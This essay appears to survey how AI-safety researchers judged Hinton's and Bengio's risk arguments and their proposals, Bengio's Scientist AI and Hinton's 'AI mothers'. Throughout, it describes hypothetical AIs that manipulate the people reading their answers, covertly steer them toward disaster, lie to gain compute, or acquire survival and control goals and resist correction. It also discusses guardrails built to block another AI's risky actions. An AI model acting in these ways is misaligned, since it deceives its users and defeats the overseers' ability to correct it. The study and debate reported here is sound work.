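Hinton does make this point when he has time, as he did with the example of robots that reroute electricity to their own chips. But journalists and readers are more likely to repeat his lines about smart things or about the two-year-old and the cauliflower. His 2015 comparison with parents and children is better than either, because he acknowledged that mothers are biologically wired to respond to their babies, and the alignment problem is how engineers could build a similar response into a machine.

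### When the missing steps came up

On 22 June 2023, a month after his essay, Bengio defended the argument in a Munk Debate, part of a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after. He and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The share of the audience who saw an existential threat fell from 67% to 64%.

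Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily and was surprised that they did not. Mitchell had argued that a superintelligent AI would be smart enough to understand what people really wanted. One commenter thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed a chance to reply that the AI would understand but not care. LeCun had argued that good people would have better AI than bad people, which is close to the objection from the EA Forum. So their opponents raised both gaps that readers had found in Bengio's essay.

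Von Wendt thought Bengio or Tegmark should have begun with orthogonality and instrumental goals and kept returning to them. He also thought the two were too alike and that Bengio and Yudkowsky might have made a stronger team, because Yudkowsky's more extreme views would have made Bengio look moderate.

The vote is poor evidence for any of this, because the voting system broke down at the end, the organisers had to collect the final votes by email, and nobody knows how many people replied. One sceptical commenter had almost the opposite reaction to von Wendt's. This commenter found the talk of paperclips and sudden self-improvement incoherent, but still moved towards Bengio, whose good points, in the commenter's view, ignored the alignment literature. Those points included that society would have less time to adapt than most people had expected, and that nobody can prepare for a risk they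 refuse to acknowledge. Bengio would therefore have been less convincing to at least one listener if he had used more of the older argument.

The clearest distortion in the exchange came from von Wendt, whose summary said that Bengio put the probability of an existential risk at 10 to 50%. Bengio corrected this in the comments, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI, not catastrophe, and came from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. He added that he had been reading a few safety papers for about a decade but had only recently begun to write about the subject.

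Another LessWrong writer who watched the debate made a more important complaint, that Bengio had come very close to conceding that AI was worth worrying about only if superhuman systems might arrive within 20 years. The writer strongly disagreed, arguing that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, everyone would call it an existential threat.

Bengio naturally emphasized shorter timelines, because they were what had alarmed him. But a public that hears the argument this way will drop it whenever progress seems to slow. Some officials did so in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent human-level AI had been "effectively proven wrong". Stuart Russell told *MIT Technology Review*, in an interview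 excerpted by Obsolete, that the case "isn't about imminence". The events of 2026 made the officials look hasty, but Russell's point would have been just as valid if progress had stopped.

### Who people think of as the voice of the argument

Press coverage quickly came to center on Hinton and Bengio. Mannie (2023) reported in Global News in June that two of AI's godfathers were now saying the technology could wipe out humanity. VentureBeat covered the dispute over extinction as an argument among deep learning pioneers, with Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun and Andrew Ng on the other. Early in 2026, Tom's Guide's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention* still presented Hinton as the person to listen to.

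*AI Risks*, an essay that Bruce Schneier wrote with Nathan Sanders for *The New York Times* in 2023, is a revealing example. It introduced "the AI safety people" by saying that their ranks included Hinton and Bengio. It then described years of battles against critics who doubted that a computer could mimic the human mind, which is the history of deep learning. People in AI safety had spent those years trying to convince deep learning researchers, among others, that they might succeed too well. The essay still included older safety arguments, such as paperclip maximisers, but it never named Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so readers would have attributed those arguments to the wrong people.

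Critics who want to refute the argument tend to address versions other than Hinton's and Bengio's. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published in November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, complained that the safety community had no standard argument or single text they could answer, but they identified Yudkowsky as its central figure. They chose to answer *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he had published with Nate Soares that September, because it came closest to a canonical case.

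Barnett and colleagues directed much of their criticism at the idea that Bengio's readers had missed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI strange preferences that nobody can predict, just as evolution left people with a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues replied that evolution can adjust only genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network, so developers mostly do get what they train for. They also thought that the bad behaviour cited in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, such as a chatbot praising Hitler, was recognisably human. A commenter on the EA Forum answered that a superintelligent human would be dangerous too, so a machine doesn't need alien preferences to be dangerous. That reply would fit Bengio's version of the argument as well as Yudkowsky's.

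Critics may have chosen Yudkowsky because he is the most extreme defender of the position, and his claim that everyone will die is easier to attack than Bengio's "could". Their choice therefore doesn't prove that the public thinks of him first. But the book also reached ordinary readers and appeared on the *New York Times* bestseller list. The Center for AI Safety had used Bengio's essay to explain rogue AI to newcomers in its *AI Safety Newsletter #8*. It later made a page for the book's readers and listed the book ahead of its own textbook.

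By then the two groups were borrowing from each other. The American publisher of Yudkowsky and Soares's book called them two of the field's earliest researchers, but began its description with the "hundreds of AI luminaries" who had warned of extinction in 2023. MIRI's introduction quoted Hinton's explanation that engineers design only a learning algorithm, which then produces networks that nobody really understands. This is a premise of MIRI's argument about inner alignment, and it is more convincing coming from a man who helped invent the method. In a quotation for the book's advertising, Bengio called its scenario "thought-provoking" and said that exploring such possibilities helps to bring out critical risks, but he stopped well short of saying that everyone would die. Schneier, whose essay had left Yudkowsky out, called the book "sober but highly readable".

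### Who minded, and who was glad

Long-time safety researchers don't seem to have complained in public that Hinton and Bengio in particular were replacing their arguments. The closest complaint is in MIRI's communications strategy (2024), which said that many staff at other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave "the watered-down version" in public. MIRI wanted governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and thought they would do so only if they understood that otherwise everyone would die, including their own children.

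This charge applies to people who believe one thing and say another, so it doesn't fit Bengio, whose public doubts seem to be his real ones. Scott Alexander made a similar point in his Astral Codex Ten review of the book. He thought that MIRI and its more cautious rivals both believed what they said, and that each also happened to think its own message was better public relations.

The early researchers also seem to have simplified their arguments without help from Hinton or Bengio. MIRI planned a short book for the general public and an online reference for the details the book would have to omit. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) told donors that the case for its new strategy was "a lot simpler and less technical" than before. It argued that people should not build superintelligence before they are ready, and that they are nowhere near ready. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone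 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Buck Shlegeris, who disagrees with MIRI on many points, called the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience. He would have told people to skip the third part, and he thought the book ignored some critical counterarguments.

Some people in the community had wanted plainer language before the 2023 warnings. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, by an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, repeated the economist Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with unusual beliefs develop a private language, which sceptical outsiders don't bother to learn. The outsiders then object to the general idea and never reach the specific arguments. Bengio's readers praised his essay partly because it used so little of that language.

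There was more enthusiasm for new speakers than for new arguments. In *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk*, LessWrong readers discussed who should talk to him. One assumed that Russell was not the right person, because otherwise the job would already be done, and thought the same was plausibly true of Yudkowsky. The reader suggested Rob Miles, who explains AI safety in videos, or Paul Christiano, and thought Bengio "might be a solid choice". MIRI said in 2024 that it was not trying to make Yudkowsky more famous, "quite the opposite", and that it would like someone else to be a spokesperson, because his time and energy were already limiting what it could do.

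*Please Be Serious*, a post on the EA Forum, was much blunter. It thanked Yudkowsky for his work and asked him to keep writing but stop appearing in public. It criticized his lack of formal qualifications, his hats, and a chaotic podcast debate that he had agreed to for $10,000. It also cited a Reddit poll of one podcaster's fans, in which 300 of 571 people said that nobody should take him seriously. Few forum readers voted for the post, and the poll is a poor guide to public opinion. But there would have been little reason to ask Yudkowsky to stop representing the movement if Hinton and Bengio had already replaced him.

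Nielsen (2025), who was not one of the pioneers, most clearly wanted a different argument. In a talk on why experts disagree about the danger, he argued that the fundamental problem is that superintelligence would give people enormous power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, even if it did exactly what they asked and never escaped control. He thought that many people had wrongly dismissed existential risk because they found rogue AI implausible. If he is right, the early researchers lost part of their audience by insisting on loss of control, the step they considered essential, and Bengio had good reason to begin with people who want to do harm.

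## How safety researchers judged the pioneers' own proposals for safe AI

A LessWrong reader had raised much the same worry as Nielsen's in 2023, about a proposal of Bengio's. On 7 May of that year, two weeks before his essay on rogue AI, Bengio outlined a machine that he thought could be immensely useful without any risk of turning on people. Hinton offered an idea of his own in 2025. Safety researchers who had welcomed the two men as allies mostly looked for ways their designs could fail, as they do with one another's.

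### A scientist with no goals

Bengio modelled his proposed AI on an idealised scientist who works out how the world behaves but never acts on it. She keeps every theory that fits the observations, gives each a probability, and answers a question by averaging the theories' predictions, with more weight on the more probable ones. Statisticians call these probabilities a Bayesian posterior.

An example with invented numbers shows why averaging makes her cautious. Suppose a company wants to release a microbe that eats spilled oil. Under one theory, which has a 95% probability of being right, the chance of serious harm is 0.1%. Under a rival theory, which has a 5% probability, it is 40%. The average, weighted by those probabilities, is about 2.1%. A regulator who accepts risks of up to 1% would approve the release if she considered only the likelier theory, but would reject it if she used the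 average.

Nobody can list every theory, so Bengio wanted large neural networks to approximate the calculation. People would choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. He thought this might avoid the alignment problem altogether, because the system would have no goals that could be wrong. Governments could then ban powerful autonomous systems until somebody proved them safe.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) developed the idea under the name Scientist AI. The paper proposed using it to speed up research, to help design safer superintelligence, and as a guardrail that checks another AI's planned actions and blocks any that are too risky. A guardrail only has to predict whether an action would be harmful, and it doesn't need goals to do that.

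Most of the available training data is human writing, and Bengio had warned that an AI that learns by imitating it might pick up a wish to survive. In *Introducing LawZero*, he suggested training something more like a psychologist, who "can study a sociopath without acting like one".

He explained how to do this in an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. Developers would label almost every sentence in the training data as something somebody said. They would label as fact only what they could verify, such as proven theorems, the output of computer programs and scientific observations. The system would then learn to explain why people said what they did. If many people write that the Earth is flat, it might be flat, but a better explanation is that they belong to a group with a false belief. Users could phrase their questions in the form reserved for facts and get an estimate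 of what is true rather than an imitation of what a person would say.

Developers would also never adjust the system based on the effects of its answers, a rule Bengio calls consequence invariance. He compared such a system to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not the forecast leads people to do something stupid.

### Tools and oracles before 2023

Safety researchers had been arguing about machines like this for more than a decade. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later helped lead Open Philanthropy, posted a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute to LessWrong. He complained, among other things, that the institute neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but doesn't drive anyone there, and Karnofsky thought people could build very powerful AI that worked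 the same way.

Yudkowsky replied the following month that a program planning for people needs some standard for ranking plans, and that people can't check every consequence of a plan too clever for them to have thought of. The program's developers would still have to get that standard right, which is much of the alignment problem.

The same year Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied oracles, AIs that act on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people who read its answers. In 2016 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will tend to be both more capable and more profitable than tools, because they can choose what to learn from and don't have to wait for a person to act on their advice. So even if somebody builds a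 safe tool, somebody else will have good reason to turn it into an agent.

### Objections and answers

The LessWrong reader who annotated Bengio's 2023 proposal immediately compared it to tool and oracle AI. The reader reproduced the technical part in full and did not object to it, but disagreed with leaving moral decisions to humans while machines did the science. The reader thought human ethics already lagged behind technology, and that the plan would speed up technology while doing little for ethics. If researchers could build an AI that was better than people at both science and ethics, the reader saw no reason to stop it from acting.

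A commenter answered that accidents and misuse are different problems, and a design that prevented accidents would be worth promoting even if it did nothing about misuse. The commenter was right, and Bengio himself had said that his plan left the political problem unsolved. In 2026 he told Wiblin that he now thought a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was probably more likely than loss of control, because he could see a way to prevent loss of control.

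The objections became more technical when Bengio's team posted its 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, on LessWrong. One critic liked its general direction but thought it drew "an overly sharp distinction" between agents and other systems. For example, a program trained to grade chess moves can play chess if someone always makes the move it grades highest, even though nothing inside the program has changed. The critic also suspected that a powerful enough system would form hypotheses about itself, and that several world models might fit the data equally well, which would leave the system some freedom in how it answered.

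The reply came from someone who seems to have worked with Bengio but was careful to say that the paper represented Bengio's views. This person described a spectrum that runs from systems almost certain to become powerful agents to systems much less likely to. An example of the first kind takes many actions a second for years and learns from a company's share price. An example of the second learns only from whether each answer was correct, and never from what the answer caused. The critic accepted the spectrum and called the direction promising, but still expected the paper's safeguards to fail against superhuman systems.

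Others in the thread argued about whether an oracle becomes an agent when people follow its advice. One side said no, because an oracle's answers depend on what is true, not on what people will do with them. The other side pointed out that many people would ask it what code to put in a robot and then use the code. Bengio got a similar question after his April 2025 talk. He agreed that people could ask an oracle how to achieve something, but said they would then be choosing to turn it into an agent. Yudkowsky's 2012 objection still applies, since people who can't judge a plan have little control over what they are choosing.

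Bengio gave his fullest answer, a mathematical one, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), which uses the board game Go as an illustration. If about one move in a hundred is good enough, and a player needs about a hundred such moves, the chance of playing a winning game at random is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A predictor that secretly steered people towards disaster would also have to choose the right misleading answers many times in a row, so dangerous predictors should be a tiny fraction of all possible ones.

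Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned this into a theorem. In simplified notation, it is:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R measures how common dangerous predictors are before training. It is the largest share of them in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how closely they match the Bayesian posterior. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is also a trillion, the upper bound is 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

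The theorem doesn't show that C is small, but Bengio and colleagues argue that it should be, because their training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause. Go gives some reason to doubt this. A network trained only to predict experts' moves plays far better than chance, although nobody rewarded it for winning, so the rarity of good players among random networks is weak evidence about trained ones. Bengio could reply that such a network imitates experts, whereas his would explain them. The critic with the chess example would presumably doubt that this difference survives in a very capable system.

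Bengio and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They describe what the labelling of text must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. Their guarantee doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, interacting groups of predictors, or agents built on top of a predictor. It also leaves open part of the problem Christiano and colleagues had posed, which is how to get an AI to report what it believes. Bengio said in his November talk that the system might withhold something it knows, but that people should be able to trust it when it is highly confident. Asked which part might prove hardest, he said that the system's internal statements might drift away from their ordinary meaning. His nonprofit, LawZero, was less guarded in its announcement of the theorem, writing that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety".

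Another LessWrong post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, raised two objections to the plan. The first was that the system's answer to a question such as how to cure cancer might include building an agent to do it. The second was that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what, because observation shows only which things occur together. A commenter thought the second objection went too far, since causes generally come before their effects and people usually describe cause and effect correctly. Bengio's better answer is that the system needs data about interventions but can get it from records of other people's actions, including scientific experiments.

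The design has moved toward what its critics wanted on one point, though Bengio may have made the change for his own reasons. In 2025, he and his colleagues suggested having the system make predictions about an imaginary world in which it didn't exist, so that it couldn't influence events through its forecasts. A critic on LessWrong listed about twenty objections to the plan, the first being that people want forecasts about the world they live in, where they will read the forecast and act on it. In the 2026 version, the system predicts what will happen if it releases a particular answer. This leaves the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts. If people trust the system enough to vote for whichever candidate it predicts will win, either prediction would be correct, so a separate program chooses between such answers by rules that people can inspect.

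### Whether anyone would use it

By 2026 the most common objection was that a Scientist AI would lose to its competitors. Wiblin made the case for working on ordinary AI instead. If the companies' current course has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, he said, and fixing their worst mistakes would bring that down to 10%, those fixes would remove four times as much risk as going from 10% to zero. Bengio answered that people should try both, and that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable to him.

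He also had a new answer to Gwern's argument. Developers could build an agent out of the predictor by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without doing harm. An agent that learned separately might find the guardrail's blind spots, so he would train the agent and the guardrail together as one network that answers different kinds of questions. He admitted that his earlier talks had focused too much on systems that aren't agents.

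The interview had a friendly but doubtful reception on the EA Forum. Under *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), a user called Linch described themselves as "broadly a big fan" but was sceptical of the strategy. Linch imagined a war in which one army's AI advises soldiers where to aim, while the other's fires a gun itself. Linch was also confused about how a system that learned only to predict could match one that had practised acting. Bengio can't yet show that it would, because nobody has trained a full-scale version.

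MichaelDickens, another user, thought the plan would be more promising after a worldwide ban on superintelligence. He still expected a Scientist AI to kill everyone, though he called it "a better starting point". Linch replied that Bengio hoped people would ask the system whether their plans were safe, and that it might answer that a given plan had an 88.5% chance of ending in doom. MichaelDickens expected that a few sane people would ask and then stop, but that many others wouldn't ask, and some would go ahead anyway for fear that somebody more reckless would get there first. He thought Bengio would share this concern, and Bengio had told Wiblin that technical safety was not enough without international agreements.

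The September 2026 paper *AI Safety* takes a more favourable view. It recommends using a Scientist AI to anticipate risks, but also calls for independent verification and operational controls around it.

### What was new

Bengio told Wiblin that earlier thinkers had expected to train an oracle by rewarding it for good predictions. Such an oracle might lie to get more computing power, or get rid of people to make the world easier to predict. That risk is a good reason for his rule about consequences, but his summary of the earlier work isn't fair. Karnofsky's tool didn't depend on rewards. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, whose paper on oracles Bengio had cited in his essay on rogue AI, had suggested rewarding an oracle only when nobody would read its answer, so that it had nothing to gain by manipulating anyone. In February 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published a long study of how to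 use language models purely as predictors.

Bengio and colleagues compare their approach with earlier work more fairly in their 2026 paper. They write that earlier researchers mostly tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed, whereas they themselves want to train one that is very unlikely to develop preferences.

| Older objection | Bengio's answer | What is new in it |
|---|---|---|
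| An oracle could manipulate the people who read its answers | Never train it on what its answers cause | The theorem; others had also tried to remove the motive |
| People can't check a plan that is too clever for them | Ask the predictor how likely the plan is to do harm | The labels that separate facts from what people said |
| Agents are more capable and more profitable | Build an agent out of the predictor | Most of it, but it gives up the original attraction of having no agent |
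| People could misuse a safe tool | Treaties and regulation | Very little |

Several critics noticed that Bengio's plan resembled earlier proposals, but they took this as a reason to expect failure rather than as a fault in his scholarship. The critic with twenty objections called the plan the latest of many oracle ideas, none of which had worked especially well, in part because people can make more money from agents. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* came closest to accusing him of reinventing an old idea. Its author had read Yudkowsky's old posts on why tool AI doesn't solve alignment, and was sure that other safety people had already tried to tell Bengio why his plan wasn't doable.

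### Hinton's AI mothers

Hinton's proposal was far less detailed. In August 2025 he told an industry conference in Las Vegas that people need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*). Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, explained that Hinton expects any capable AI to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and that the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He thinks trying to keep machines permanently submissive won't work (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*).

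Hinton also argued that most of these AI mothers wouldn't delete their maternal instinct. SaskToday quoted him as saying they wouldn't want to, "because they don't want us to die". Omohundro had argued in 2008 that a system with a goal will usually resist changes to it, and Yudkowsky used to illustrate the point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Hinton drew a hopeful conclusion from the same reasoning, but it also implies that a machine whose instinct was slightly wrong would resist correction. Developers would have to get the instinct right before the machine was powerful enough to refuse changes.

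The idea of a machine that cares about people is as old as Yudkowsky's institute, which set out to build a "friendly" AI. Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, said in 2023 that he wanted superintelligent machines to see people as parents see their children. Hinton had already made the comparison with mothers and babies in 2015. Among safety researchers, the closest match is probably Steven Byrnes. He has spent years studying how the human brain produces social instincts such as compassion, hoping that engineers could build something similar into AI.

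LeCun also claimed the idea. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* quoted him calling it "a simplified version" of what he had said for years, that developers should hardwire an AI's objectives and guardrails. But he considered empathy and submission to humans the two most important guardrails, and Hinton had just said that submission would fail.

Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher and an old friend of Hinton's, told CNN, in a report that KVIA carried, that he had framed the matter wrongly. She said that nobody should have to give up their dignity. She had a point, because a baby has very limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at night, for example, but it can't influence where the family lives.

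Published replies to Hinton's speech from long-time safety researchers are hard to find. They may have seen little in it to examine. Most of them already agreed that a superintelligence should care about people, and they had spent years studying how to make it do so, a question Hinton left to future research. He kept promoting the idea, and in December he told Zhao that maternal instincts were the key to preventing a takeover.

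### Gentler or harsher than for a stranger?

Published reactions to Bengio's plan were polite, and may have been milder than what people thought. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expresses "a lot of respect" for him but calls the plan unworkable. Its author later admitted to giving the plan's good points extra emphasis to seem even-handed. A commenter on the piece had written a similar but more pessimistic critique and decided not to post it on LessWrong.

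Bengio's name also got the plan more attention than a stranger's would have. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives his and LawZero's importance as its reason for discussing the plan at all. By the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and a major machine learning conference invited Bengio to present the idea in 2026 (*Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*). The effect of fame is even clearer for Hinton, because newspapers would not have reported an unknown speaker's suggestion that AI should be more like a mother.

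Safety researchers may also have held Bengio to a higher standard because he was famous. Readers who assume he has heard the old objections will be less patient when he seems not to have answered them, whereas they would probably encourage a newcomer and link to Yudkowsky's posts.

The best available comparison is with Karnofsky, who proposed a similar kind of machine eleven years earlier. He was well known as a charity evaluator but had no standing in AI research, and he was criticising the forum's founder on the founder's own site. He still got a long and careful answer. His proposal had the same central difficulty as Bengio's, which is that taking advice from a machine much cleverer than its users may be as dangerous as letting it act. This suggests that Bengio's reputation affected how politely people disagreed with him more than whether they disagreed.

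One comparison is not conclusive, and critics always knew whose plan they were judging. Bengio's next experiments should be easier to judge on their merits. He told Wiblin that LawZero would use his method to train small models from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data.
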